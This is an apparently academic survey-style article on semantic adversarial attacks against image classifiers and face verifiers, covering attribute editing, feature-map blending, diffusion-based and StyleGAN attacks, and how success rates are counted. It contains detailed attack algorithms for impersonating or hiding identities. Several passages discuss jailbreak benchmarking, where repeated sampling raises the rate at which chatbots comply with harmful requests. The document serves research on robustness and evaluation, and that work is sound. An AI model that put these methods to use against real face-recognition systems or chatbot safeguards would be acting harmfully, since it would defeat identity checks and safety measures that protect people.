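A Fader Network avoids this by removing the attribute from the latent code. During training, a second network learns to predict from the code whether the person wears glasses, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. Once the code contains no information about the glasses, only the attribute value determines whether the decoder draws them. The decoder also accepts values between yes and no, so each attribute works like a slider.

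The AttGAN paper argues that requiring the code to keep no trace of the attributes is too strict. Its editor drops that requirement and checks the finished image instead. A classifier tests whether the image has the requested attribute, another network tests whether it looks real, and a third check requires the editor to reproduce the original photograph when given the original attribute values.

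StarGAN is trained to edit a photograph and then reverse the edit. Training penalises any difference between the restored image and the original, which discourages changes beyond the requested edit.

### Searching over attribute values

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, change only the attribute values. Their main target is a classifier that labels faces as male or female, trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. With x as the photograph, a as the attribute values, G as the editor and f as the target model, the attack works as follows:

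1. Start from an initial set of attribute values a.
2. Generate the edited image x' = G(x, a).
3. Run the target model on x' and compute the loss.
4. Send the gradient back through the target model and the editor, and update a with one Adam step.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

The attack keeps each attribute value between −3 and 3 for Fader Networks and between −1 and 1 for AttGAN. A Fader Network's attribute values normally run from 0 to 1, so the attack can exaggerate an attribute far beyond anything in the training data.

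The loss is an untargeted version of CW's logit margin, but the printed formula has its sign reversed. With i as the original class, it is

max(0, largest other logit − f(x')_i).

If the original class has a logit of 5 and the other class has 2, this is already zero. The gradient is then zero too, and the published algorithm stops when the loss reaches zero, so the attack would end before changing anything. The intended loss must be

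max(0, f(x')_i − largest other logit),

which is 3 in the example and falls to zero when the other class catches up. Unlike CW, the attack has no distance term and no constant c, because it relies on the editor to keep the image looking like a face.

### Whether more attributes make a stronger attack

Joshi and colleagues attacked 500 test images with several editors. The table gives the classifier's accuracy afterwards, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. For comparison, they drew ten random settings of the same attributes for each image and kept the one with the highest loss.

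| Editor | Attributes the attack could change | Accuracy after search (%) | Accuracy after random draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader Network | Eyeglasses | 52 | 89 |
| Fader Network | Age | 35 | 96 |
| Fader Network | Nose shape | 14 | 90 |
| Fader Network | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3 | 89 |
| Fader Network | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1 | 81 |
| Fader Network | Eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3 | 87 |
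| Three Fader Networks in a row | Eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18 | 56 |
| Three Fader Networks in a row | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20 | 93 |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70 | 33 |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39 | 40 |

They conclude that changing more attributes makes an attack stronger, and their results with single Fader Networks support this. (They write the opposite in one sentence, but it contradicts the results and is evidently a slip.) Changing eyeglasses alone left the classifier with 52% accuracy, while changing eyeglasses, chubbiness and pale skin left it with 3%. Against a second classifier, which judged age, attacks on one attribute left accuracy at 48% to 70%, and attacks on three attributes through a single editor left it at 7% to 28%.

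Adding an attribute sometimes weakened the attack, although in principle it never should, since the search could leave the extra attribute unchanged. Changing eyeglasses, age and nose shape through three editors in a row left accuracy at 18%, compared with 14% for nose shape alone, although editing an image three times also blurs it. With five AttGAN attributes, ten random draws did far better than the gradient search, so the search must have missed many settings that fool the classifier. Part of the improvement from the sixth attribute may therefore come from a luckier search. With random draws, adding eyebrows made the attack slightly weaker.

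To isolate the effect of the number of attributes, Joshi and colleagues replaced the faces with 500 artificial data points of 100 values each, scattered around ten shrunken MNIST digits. They trained a small network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, then let an attack change each point only along k fixed directions. The network's accuracy fell as k rose. Adding to a point's components along these directions fooled the network more often than rescaling them.

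### What the theorem bounds

Their theorem covers an even simpler case. The data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class, centred at θ and −θ with spread σ. A linear classifier labels x by the sign of w·x, where w has length 1. The attacker may add any combination of k directions, the columns of a matrix U, as long as no value changes by more than ε. The theorem limits the probability that some permitted change fools the classifier:

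error ≤ exp(−(w·θ − k·A·B·ε)² / 2σ²).

A is a norm of U, and B is the size of the largest overlap between w and any one of the k directions. The distance from a class centre to the decision boundary is w·θ, and the attacker can push a point at most k·A·B·ε towards that boundary. The bound applies only when w·θ ≥ k·A·B·ε.

Suppose the centre is 3σ from the boundary and A·B·ε stays at 0.5σ. With one direction, the error is at most exp(−2.5²/2), or 4.4%. With four directions, it is at most 61%. With six, the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the error.

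The theorem therefore gives an upper bound on the damage such an attack can do. The bound rises with k, but this does not prove that the actual error rises too. Joshi and colleagues also say that the analysis does not apply directly to deep networks. The conference supplement to *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* states the bound with √k instead of k, although its proof ends with k. The square root would be correct if B were the Euclidean length of the vector of k overlaps instead of the largest overlap.

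### Blending feature maps

Qiu and colleagues attempted a harder task, making a face verifier mistake one person for another chosen in advance. They retrained StarGAN on CelebA at 112 by 112 pixels and selected 17 attributes that can change without changing a person's identity, such as hair colour, eyeglasses and smiling. For each pair of people, they ran the attack 17 times, adding or removing one attribute each time.

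With c as the original attributes and c_new as the list with one attribute changed, the simplest attack blends the two lists:

c* = α·c + (1 − α)·c_new, x* = G(x, c*).

The attacker can adjust only α, a single number between 0 and 1. SemanticAdv instead splits the editor into its encoder G_enc and decoder G_dec, and blends the feature maps of the original and the edited face:

f* = β ⊙ G_enc(x, c) + (1 − β) ⊙ G_enc(x, c_new), x* = G_dec(f*).

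Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and β is a tensor with one weight between 0 and 1 for each value in the feature map. The decoder reproduces the original face when every weight is 1 and produces the full edit when every weight is 0. Because StarGAN's reproductions are imperfect, the attack first looks for a slightly different input whose reproduction matches the original photograph as closely as possible.

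Adam then adjusts β, for up to 200 or 500 steps depending on the threshold, to minimise

max(κ, d(x*, target)) + λ · S(β),

where d is the distance between the two embeddings. The first term stops falling once the distance reaches the match threshold κ. S is a smoothness penalty that adds up the squared differences between the weights at neighbouring positions in the feature map, with h as the row and w as the column:

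S(β) = Σ ‖β_(h+1,w) − β_(h,w)‖² + Σ ‖β_(h,w+1) − β_(h,w)‖².

The same method works with other editors. Qiu and colleagues applied it to street scenes, using an editor that generates an image from a map of labelled regions. They inserted a car near a pedestrian and blended the feature maps until a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, no longer detected the pedestrian. On average, 83.8% of the model's pixel labels matched the attacker's target map.

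### How far the attack is about the attribute

Qiu and colleagues tested the two kinds of blending on one verifier, the 101-layer ResNet trained with a softmax loss. The table gives success rates for images generated and tested with thresholds set at the same false-positive rate. The layer sizes in their supplement show how many numbers each attack could adjust.

| What the attack blends | Free values | Success at 1 in 1,000 (%) | Success at 1 in 10,000 (%) |
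|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute values | 1 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| First map after the encoder's last shrinking step | 401,408 | 99.38 | 59.53 |
| Second map after that step | 401,408 | 100.00 | 98.44 |
| Last map before the decoder enlarges the image | 401,408 | 100.00 | 99.45 |
| Map after the first enlargement | 802,816 | 100.00 | 97.58 |
| Map after the second enlargement | 1,605,632 | 99.69 | 73.52 |

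They also tested the full edit with no adversarial search. Even counting the best of the 17 attributes for each face, the edit fooled each of the four verifiers on only one to four of the 1,280 faces (0.08% to 0.31%) at the looser threshold, and on none at the stricter ones. A false-positive rate of one in 1,000 lets through about 0.1% of pairs of different people anyway, so the edit was hardly better than chance. Blending attribute values had the same success rate as the plain edit on each verifier, so adjusting α apparently gained nothing.

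Qiu and colleagues conclude that the success comes from the adversarial perturbation that the blending adds. They suggest that the feature map works better because it gives the attack more freedom. SemanticAdv uses the last map before the decoder enlarges the image, which has 512 channels of 28 by 28 values, or 401,408 in all. The image has 37,632 values, so the attack can adjust nearly eleven times as many numbers as a pixel attack on the same photograph. The smoothness penalty reduces the effective number, but it applies only between neighbouring positions within each channel, so even a perfectly smooth β would leave 512 weights to choose.

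The count alone overstates the attack's freedom, because each blended value must lie between its values for the original and edited faces. This resembles an L_infinity limit, but it applies to features instead of pixels, and the chosen attribute determines how far each feature can move. The search only selects values within those ranges. These limits may explain why the largest map did not give the best attack. That map lies close to the output, where blending is more like mixing the pixels of two similar photographs.

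Some attributes work better than others. At the looser threshold, nearly every attribute succeeded almost 100% of the time. At the stricter threshold of one in 10,000, a slightly open mouth and arched eyebrows succeeded less than half the time, while pale skin and eyeglasses succeeded more often. Qiu and colleagues infer that verifiers are more robust to local changes of shape than to changes of colour. Another possible explanation is that an edit confined to the mouth probably changes fewer features by a useful amount, which leaves the search less room. Blending in a meaningless edit of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

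The failure of attribute blending does not refute the method of Joshi and colleagues, who had an easier task. Their classifier had only two labels, and their attack could exaggerate an attribute instead of staying between the original and the edit. Qiu and colleagues had to bring a face close to one particular stranger. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested an intermediate case. They ran the earlier method with AttGAN, changing only age, against a classifier that recognises 307 people, and counted any wrong name as a success. The attack succeeded on 71.8% of images. Changing a few attribute values can be enough to make a model wrong, but it seems far from enough to make the model give one particular wrong answer about a face.

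### Colour and texture

Attacks on colour and texture need no labelled attributes, so they work on photographs of any subject. The simplest is Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-and-saturation shift. It has two adjustable numbers, but like the age edit, it can succeed by producing any wrong label.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad et al., 2019) introduces two attacks that give the attacker more control. The colour attack, cAdv, uses a network that colours black-and-white photographs from a few colour hints. The attack adjusts these hints until the recoloured image fools the target model. The texture attack, tAdv, transfers texture from another photograph. Newer methods are still compared with both, including the diffusion attack in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025).

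### An attack through a diffusion model

Wang and colleagues replace the attribute editor with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. To train one, researchers mix a photograph x_0 with random noise w:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · w.

As t increases, a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the photograph gradually disappears. A network learns to estimate the noise in x_t, and subtracting its estimates in small steps turns noise into an image. Wang and colleagues use a version called DDIM that adds no new randomness during these steps, so the same noisy starting point always gives the same image. An attacker can therefore convert a photograph to its noisy form, alter that form, and generate a changed photograph from it.

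Their main method, semantic transformation, has four steps:

1. Convert the photograph x to its noisy form in 40 steps.
2. Generate an image x' from it and compute λ · LPIPS(x, x') − KL(f(x), f(x')). The KL term measures how much the target model's predictions for the two images differ, and λ is 1.
3. Lower this loss over 15 rounds by adjusting the noisy form, the diffusion model's weights, or both. Add another 15 rounds whenever the label has not changed.
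4. Generate the final image in 40 steps.

Minimising the loss keeps the two images perceptually similar while pushing the model's predictions for them apart. As with SemanticAdv, the search has a great deal of freedom. The noisy form has as many values as the image, 196,608 at 256 by 256 pixels, and no labelled attribute limits how they change.

A faster method, latent masking, needs no gradient search. It uses a map of the regions that most influence the classifier to choose a mask m, then copies those regions from the noisy form of another person's photograph:

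x'_T = (1 − m) · source_T + m · other_T.

If the resulting image does not fool the classifier, the attack lowers a threshold δ and tries again. This threshold makes more sense as a percentile cut-off, because lowering it then enlarges the mask. The paper instead describes δ as the percentage of the map that the mask keeps, but lowering that percentage would shrink the mask and weaken the attack.

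The table gives white-box results for 500 images and the 307-person classifier. FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and lower is better. Two sets of unaltered photographs scored 30.7.

| Attack | Success (%) | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttGAN, age only | 71.8 | 48.9 | 50 |
| Transformation, noisy form | 100.0 | 37.9 | 37 |
| Transformation, model weights | 99.2 | 36.6 | 31 |
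| Transformation, both | 99.4 | 36.7 | 31 |
| Masking, six versions | 98.8 to 99.8 | 64 to 67 | 19 to 27 |

Neither method lets the attacker choose a change such as blond hair. The white-box transformation penalises perceptual distance and tends to make small, local changes, so it is closer to the LPIPS attack by Laidlaw and colleagues than to an attribute edit. Masking copies features that a person could name, such as eyes or a nose, but it takes them from someone else's face and selects regions that matter for identity. If it copies enough of them, the classifier's new answer may be correct.

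### Later attacks on faces

More recent work brings back some control over what changes. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes an attack that optimises several attributes at once in a diffusion model's internal features. *Adv-TGD* (2026) guides the edit with a vision-language model's text description of the target person, and reports an average impersonation success rate of 85.9% across four face models. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports white-box success rates by attribute, mostly above 90% and never below 80%.

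The most detailed recent evidence comes from Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, whose attack is called BoundStyle. It hides a person's identity instead of impersonating someone else. The editor is StyleGAN3, a network that generates faces from a latent code, and the attack is essentially PGD on that code:

1. Find a code l that makes StyleGAN3 reproduce the photograph, and fine-tune the generator so that the match is nearly exact.
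2. Add a random change δ to the code, with an L_2 norm no greater than a limit r.
3. Generate the face and measure the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of another photograph of the same person.
4. Move δ in the direction that lowers the similarity, and shrink it back to length r if it has become too long.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for 30 rounds in all.

The limit applies to the latent code, so the pixels may change by any amount. Shapira and colleagues ran BoundStyle on seven face-recognition models, with the match threshold set to give a false-positive rate of one in 100. They compared it with DiffPrivate, which alters a diffusion model's latent code and takes 79 seconds per image, against 8 for BoundStyle. They also asked 181 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The table gives the share of matching pairs that the models recognised in each of two sets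 of photographs, averaged over the seven models. The last column gives people's accuracy on images from both sets combined.

| Attack and limit | Models, LFW (%) | Models, VGG-Face (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 | 85 |
| BoundStyle, 1 | 93 | 81 | 65 |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 74 | 60 | 48 |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 46 | 37 | 33 |
| DiffPrivate, 2 | 98 | 67 | 70 |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 74 | 32 | 55 |
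| DiffPrivate, 6 | 35 | 16 | 47 |

BoundStyle misled people more often than it misled the models at every limit in the table. Many of its successes are probably not adversarial examples, because people would not recognise the faces either. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat the largest limits as stress tests.

DiffPrivate at its largest limit hurt the models' performance more than people's, but part of its strength seems to come from hidden pixel noise. Its changes contain more fine detail than BoundStyle's. When Shapira and colleagues added examples with pixel noise to a defence's training, one network's accuracy against DiffPrivate rose by up to 9.3 percentage points, while its accuracy against BoundStyle changed by only about one point in either direction. An attack can therefore use a generative model and produce a visibly edited face, yet still depend partly on the kind of perturbation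 that CW makes.

BoundStyle shows no clear sign of such noise. Its most common changes are to apparent age, lighting, the nose, head pose and face width. Shapira and colleagues identified these changes afterwards by looking for patterns in the altered codes. A user of the attack cannot choose to change only the pose, as they could with an editor that has labelled attributes.

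## Comparing success rates image by image

CW makes one adversarial example from each source photograph, while SemanticAdv makes 17, one for each attribute it can edit. SemanticAdv's success rate therefore depends on how many of the 17 must work for a photograph to count as a success. Against one of the four face verifiers that Qiu and colleagues tested, the success rate for the same set of images is 100%, 77% or 20%, depending on the counting rule.

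### Best, average and worst

Qiu and colleagues define three rates:

- The best rate is the share of faces for which at least one attribute's image fools the verifier. They also call this the instance-wise success rate.
- The average rate is the share of all images that fool the verifier.
- The worst rate is the share of faces for which every attribute's image fools the verifier.

Suppose an attack tries three attributes on each of four faces, and succeeds with 3, 2, 2 and 1 of them respectively. The best rate is 100%, because every face has at least one success. The average is 8 out of 12, or 67%. The worst is 25%, because all three attributes succeed on only one face.

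Trying a fourth attribute could only raise the best rate or lower the worst rate, if it changed them at all. Best and worst rates are therefore comparable only between attacks with the same number of attributes. The worst rate is also a poor measure of an attack's strength, since an attacker needs only one image that works. It is more useful to someone testing a verifier, because it shows how many faces are vulnerable to every edit.

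Other papers use "best" differently. In Carlini and Wagner's tables, the best and worst cases refer to the easiest and hardest target classes. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks (prompts that make a chatbot break its rules), uses "best" for the success rate of the strongest single version of an attack. For SemanticAdv, that would be the rate of the most successful attribute. Qiu and colleagues use "best" for the share of faces on which at least one attribute works, which can be much higher because different attributes may work on different faces.

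### The white-box results

Qiu and colleagues drew 1,280 people at random from CelebA and gave each a target person to impersonate. With 17 attributes, SemanticAdv produced 21,760 images for each verifier and threshold, while CW produced 1,280. The verifiers were ResNets with 50 or 101 layers, trained with a softmax loss or a cosine loss, which works on the angles between embeddings. The table gives success rates in per cent at three false-positive rates.

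| False-positive rate | Attack and counting rule | 50 layers, softmax | 101 layers, softmax | 50 layers, cosine | 101 layers, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | CW | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All three | SemanticAdv, best | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | SemanticAdv, average | 98.98 | 99.29 | 99.97 | 99.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | SemanticAdv, worst | 91.95 | 93.98 | 99.53 | 99.77 |
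| 3 in 10,000 | SemanticAdv, average | 97.72 | 97.35 | 99.92 | 99.72 |
| 3 in 10,000 | SemanticAdv, worst | 83.75 | 79.06 | 98.98 | 96.64 |
| 1 in 10,000 | SemanticAdv, average | 83.53 | 76.64 | 95.57 | 91.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | SemanticAdv, worst | 33.59 | 19.84 | 67.03 | 48.67 |

CW's success rate and SemanticAdv's best success rate are both 100% in all twelve tests. This shows that none of the verifiers can withstand an attacker who has its weights, but not which attack is stronger or which verifier is weaker.

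The average success rate does differ between the verifiers. At a false-match rate of one in 10,000, the attack succeeded more often on the two trained with the cosine loss than on the softmax versions, even though the cosine-loss verifiers were slightly more accurate on ordinary pairs of photographs. Their match thresholds were also looser (distances of 0.86 and 0.81, against 0.66 and 0.60 for softmax), so the attack did not have to bring the two embeddings as close together.

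One published figure seems to conflict with the table. When Qiu and colleagues compared feature maps on the 101-layer softmax network, they reported 99.45% at one in 10,000 for the map that SemanticAdv normally uses, but did not state their counting rule. The figure is probably a best rate from a separate run in which the attack failed on seven of 1,280 faces. It is too high to be the average, which is 76.64%, and the rates for all the feature maps correspond to whole numbers of faces out of 1,280.

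### Some faces are easy for every attribute

On the 101-layer softmax network at one in 10,000, an average of 13 of the 17 attributes worked on each face. If each attribute succeeded 76.64% of the time, independently of the others, all 17 would succeed on

0.7664^17 ≈ 0.011

of faces, or about 14 of the 1,280. If the attributes had unequal success rates with the same average, the product would be smaller, so 1.1% is the most that independence allows. The observed worst rate was 19.84%, which is 254 faces. The next table repeats the calculation for all four networks at the same threshold.

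| Network | Average (%) | Highest worst rate if independent (%) | Observed worst rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, softmax | 83.53 | 4.7 | 33.59 |
| 101 layers, softmax | 76.64 | 1.1 | 19.84 |
| 50 layers, cosine | 95.57 | 46.3 | 67.03 |
| 101 layers, cosine | 91.13 | 20.6 | 48.67 |

Successes cluster on certain faces in every case. One likely reason is that some people start out closer to their targets, so any edit gives the search enough room to succeed. Another is that the 17 runs partly repeat one search, because each adjusts the same set of about 400,000 blending weights.

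But success also depends on the attribute. For every face, at least one of the 17 attributes worked, and on the 1,026 faces where some attributes failed, an average of 12 worked. If only the face mattered, either all 17 attributes would work on a given face or none would, and the best, average and worst success rates would be equal.

### Why the best rate approaches 100%

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

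1 − (1 − p)^K.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time and so has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. The table shows the effect of 17 attempts on each of 1,280 faces.

| Success rate of each attempt | Best of 17 | Expected number of faces that resist all 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58.2% | 535 |
| 10% | 83.3% | 213 |
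| 20% | 97.7% | 29 |
| 30% | 99.8% | 3 |
| 40% | 99.98% | 0.2 |

If attempts are independent, an attack that works only 40% of the time has about a four in five chance of reaching a best rate of 100% on this test. A best rate of 100% is therefore a poor measure of how often a single attempt works.

This effect is weaker when successes cluster on the same faces. Suppose each attribute has a 40% chance of success on half the faces and never succeeds on the other half. The average rate is still 20%, but the best rate is only about 50%, compared with 97.7% in the table. Even a best rate of 100% guarantees only one success per face, so the average rate could be as low as 1/17, or 5.9%.

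In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues found the same pattern in jailbreaks. They varied the settings that control how randomly a chatbot chooses its words. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose with randomness. Many requests that had almost no chance of success gained a small one as randomness increased.

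Chouldechova and colleagues also show that the number of attempts can decide a comparison. An earlier study had reported 89% success for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. That study sampled 392 responses to each request with the new method and kept the most promising, but sampled only one with the established method. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. They then sent plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, 50 times each. At least one response complied for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts, although the two studies judged success differently.

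Without the adversarial search, even the best of SemanticAdv's 17 edits almost never fools a verifier. Photographs of 17 unrelated people would succeed slightly more often, with about a 1.7% chance of at least one false match at the loosest threshold. Extra attempts alone therefore do not explain SemanticAdv's 100% success rate, but counting only the best of the 17 edits hides the failures of individual attributes.

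### Whether the best rate is fair

Qiu and colleagues call the best rate the fair comparison with pixel attacks. A good argument for this is that a white-box attacker can try all 17 attributes on a private copy of the verifier and use only an image that works, so the best rate measures what such an attacker can achieve. CW as originally described also makes many attempts, because it searches over penalty weights.

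Qiu and colleagues ran CW only once per face, for up to 1,000 steps, with a fixed weight of 5 on the penalty for pixel differences. At the three thresholds in the table, SemanticAdv ran for up to 500 steps per attribute, or 8,500 per face. Each of its steps also runs part of the image editor, so the difference in computing time is probably larger than the 8.5 to 1 ratio of steps.

This imbalance did not reduce CW's success rate, which was already 100%, but it does affect how to interpret the tie. At one in 10,000, CW succeeded on every face with one run, while one run of SemanticAdv succeeded 77% to 96% of the time, depending on the network. This comparison is also unequal, because CW had twice as many steps in its single run. Without the usual search over weights, some of CW's changes were probably larger than necessary. The published results include CW's success rates but not the sizes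 of its changes.

The average rate is more useful if the attacker must use a particular edit, such as glasses they can wear, or if an experimenter wants to know how dependable the method is. A paper can report both rates, as long as it does not compare one attack's best attempt with another's single attempt and conclude that the attacks are equally strong.

### Equal steps

The published rates are enough to estimate what SemanticAdv would achieve with CW's 1,000 steps. That allows two attributes at 500 steps each. Suppose the attacker picks two of the 17 at random for each face. If m attributes fail on a face, the chance that both picks fail is

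m(m − 1) / (17 × 16).

For the 101-layer softmax network at one in 10,000, the average rate means m averages 3.97, the worst rate means m is zero for 19.84% of faces, and the best rate means m is never 17. The overall success rate is highest, at 94%, if failures are spread evenly over the remaining faces, and lowest, at 81%, if they are concentrated on as few as possible. With equal steps, SemanticAdv would therefore fall short of CW's 100%. An attacker who knew which attributes work best could do better than one who chose at random.

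An experimenter could instead give CW 8,500 steps. This would allow about 940 steps for each of nine penalty weights, which is usually enough. It could not raise the success rate, but it would probably produce smaller changes and so make the comparison of appearance fairer.

### Rules for a fair count

These rules apply to any comparison between a pixel attack and an attack with several attributes:

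1. Count pairs of source and target faces, and leave out any pair that the verifier already accepts before the attack.
2. Give both attacks the same number of attempts. For a pixel attack, each attempt should start from a different random point, because repeating an identical run gives an identical image.
3. Give both attacks the same number of passes through the target model, and report the time spent in the image editor separately. Equal attempts do not guarantee equal computation.
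4. Run every attempt, even after one has succeeded. Stopping early does not change the best rate, but it makes the average and worst rates impossible to calculate.
5. Report the success rate of each attribute as well as the best and average rates.
6. Plot the share of faces fooled against the number of attempts or gradient steps.
7. If both attacks reach 100%, use a stricter threshold or fewer steps until their results differ.

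The second rule takes some thought to apply when the attacks work differently. For the jailbreak comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 versions of each prompt that the established method produces as it runs, to match the new method's 392 responses. A CW run also produces many intermediate images, but consecutive ones are nearly identical, so runs from new random starting points are a better match for a semantic attack's separate attributes.

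The curve in the sixth rule requires no further attacks if the experimenter has recorded every result. For a face on which s of the 17 attributes work, the chance that k randomly chosen attributes include at least one success is

1 − C(17 − s, k) / C(17, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging this over all the faces gives one point on the curve. If five attributes work on a face, the chance is 29% with one attempt, 68% with three and 99.7% with ten. The curve starts at the average rate and ends at the best rate, so readers can see how quickly the attack gets from one to the other. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* makes a similar case for reporting the spread of results alongside the best, because the best alone cannot distinguish a consistently strong attack from one that needed a long search.

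Stricter rules for counting success can also lower the rate when the attack stays the same. *The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that a jailbreak's success rate can fall sharply when the test requires ten successes instead of one. A paper that reports a worst rate therefore also needs to give the number of attributes.

### A comparison with almost no pixel limit

Joshi and colleagues provide the other main comparison with CW. They ran several other attacks on their classifier, which labels faces as male or female. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on 500 attacked images.

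| Attack | Accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|
| CW, L_infinity | 0.0 |
| Semantic, three attributes | 1.0 |
| Semantic, one attribute | 14.0 |
| PGD | 26.2 |
| Small rotations and shifts | 41.0 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 91.6 |

They conclude that their semantic attack is comparable to CW and stronger than PGD. To make the test fair, they limited the pixel attacks to an L_infinity change of 1.74, the largest that their multi-attribute attacks had made.

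How large that limit is depends on the pixel scale. Joshi and colleagues scaled their images to run from −1 to 1, so 1.74 is 87% of the full range, or about 222 of 255 levels. That is nearly 28 times the usual limit of 8/255. An attacker could mix 13% of the original image with 87% of any other photograph and stay within the limit. Painting every face a uniform mid-grey would also be allowed, since no value would change by more than 1.

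The limit is so high because a semantic edit may turn one bright pixel almost black, for example at the edge of a pair of glasses, while changing most of the face very little. Under the same limit, a pixel attack can change all 196,608 values in the image by that much. Matching the attacks on L_infinity therefore meant that the pixel attacks could change the image far more than the semantic attack had.

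With so much freedom to change pixels, a working attack should reduce accuracy to 0%, as CW did. PGD left 26.2% of the images correctly classified, which suggests that it was badly tuned or faulty. Joshi and colleagues do not give its step size or number of steps. The cause could be either of PGD's usual weaknesses, its fixed step size or its cross-entropy loss. For example, a step of a quarter of the limit would move every pixel by more than a fifth of the full range, too coarse for a careful search.

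The result for the fast gradient sign method is even stranger, because the attack left accuracy at 91.6%. Replacing every face with a plain grey image would reduce accuracy further. The classifier would give all the images the same label, so accuracy would fall to the share of faces with that label, which is about half if the set contains similar numbers of men and women. One huge step in a fixed direction can easily overshoot, which may explain the result, but a baseline that reduces accuracy less than erasing the images is not a valid test of the method.

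The difference between CW and the three-attribute attack is also small, at five of the 500 images (one per cent). If both attacks were equally strong, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that five disagreements all favoured the same attack, so the test does not clearly show that one is stronger. The results show that three attributes are enough to fool this classifier on nearly every face, but not how the attack compares with a pixel attack under a meaningful limit.

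Joshi and colleagues also count attempts differently from Qiu and colleagues. The 14% accuracy for one attribute comes from nose shape, the strongest of three attributes tested separately. Attacks using age and eyeglasses left accuracy at 35% and 52%. Under the instance-wise rule, an image would count as fooled if any of the three attacks worked. If the three succeeded independently, accuracy would be 0.14 × 0.35 × 0.52, or about 2.5%. If they tended to succeed on the same images, accuracy would be higher, but it could not exceed 14%. The 1% accuracy is also the strongest result from several combinations of attributes.

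Images that the classifier got wrong before the attack also lower its accuracy after the attack. The main paper gives the classifier's ordinary accuracy as 99.7%, but the supplement gives 95.6%. At the lower figure, about 22 of the 500 images would have been wrong without any attack.

A more informative experiment would lower the pixel limit until PGD or CW left the same 1% accuracy as the semantic attack. Readers could compare the resulting limit, such as 2/255 or 20/255, with limits in other studies. It would show what size of pixel change reduces accuracy as much as the semantic edits do, without implying that the two kinds of change are the same size.

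### How recent papers count

Recent papers on face attacks often avoid the best-of-many problem but are unclear about other parts of how they count successes. *DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) alters faces with a diffusion model and makes one adversarial face for each pair of source and target. It uses 1,000 source faces from each of two datasets, in five groups of 200 pairs. Its success rate is the share of pairs that match, so it is a single-attempt rate. The paper compares this rate with those of several pixel-noise attacks, but not with CW's.

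Their match threshold corresponds to a false-positive rate of one in 100, ten times the highest rate in SemanticAdv's tests. An average of 4.3% of pairs matched before any attack, and the rate reached 13.6% for one network on one dataset, so a paper should report this rate or remove those pairs. A single run on 1,000 pairs can give only multiples of 0.1%, so published rates such as 87.72% must be averages over several runs or leave out some of the pairs.

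*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* makes one adversarial face per attribute and reports each attribute's rate separately, so readers don't have to infer these rates from a best-of-many figure. In its attack on Amazon's face-comparison service, the attacker submits 100 face images for comparison with the target and uses the similarity scores to build the adversarial face. The paper counts this as a single query because none of the 100 images depends on an earlier score, but an operator who limits the number of comparisons would count 100. More than 93% of the adversarial faces passed at the service's default threshold of 0.8, and at most 13.7% scored above 0.99.

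*SAP-DIFF* (2025), which places a generated patch on the face, reports the number of queries next to each success rate, with a dash for attacks that never query the target. This is good practice for a black-box test, because queries cost money and may alert the operator. But the query count leaves out the work attackers do on their own models, where an attack with no queries may have taken thousands of gradient steps.

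## Transfer to other models and resistance to defences

CW and SemanticAdv both fool the verifier on every face when the attacker has its weights, so researchers need harder tests to separate them, such as trying the images on a model the attacker never saw or on one with a defence. SemanticAdv beat CW in nearly every published comparison of this kind. However, much of its lead may come from making larger changes to the image, because only the pixel attacks had a limit or penalty on the size of their changes.

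### Why the smallest change transfers poorly

Adversarial examples can transfer because different models have similar decision boundaries. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured these boundaries and found them close together in every kind of direction, adversarial or not. An image that goes well past one model's boundary will therefore often cross another's. With κ at zero, CW searches for the smallest change that works, so it stops where the target class barely overtakes the others, and a model whose boundary lies slightly further out still classifies the image correctly.

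Direction matters too. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) treats the loss as linear near the image. A change of L_2 length ε along the attacked model's gradient then raises another model's loss by

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where g is the other model's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. On the attacked model itself, cos θ is 1.

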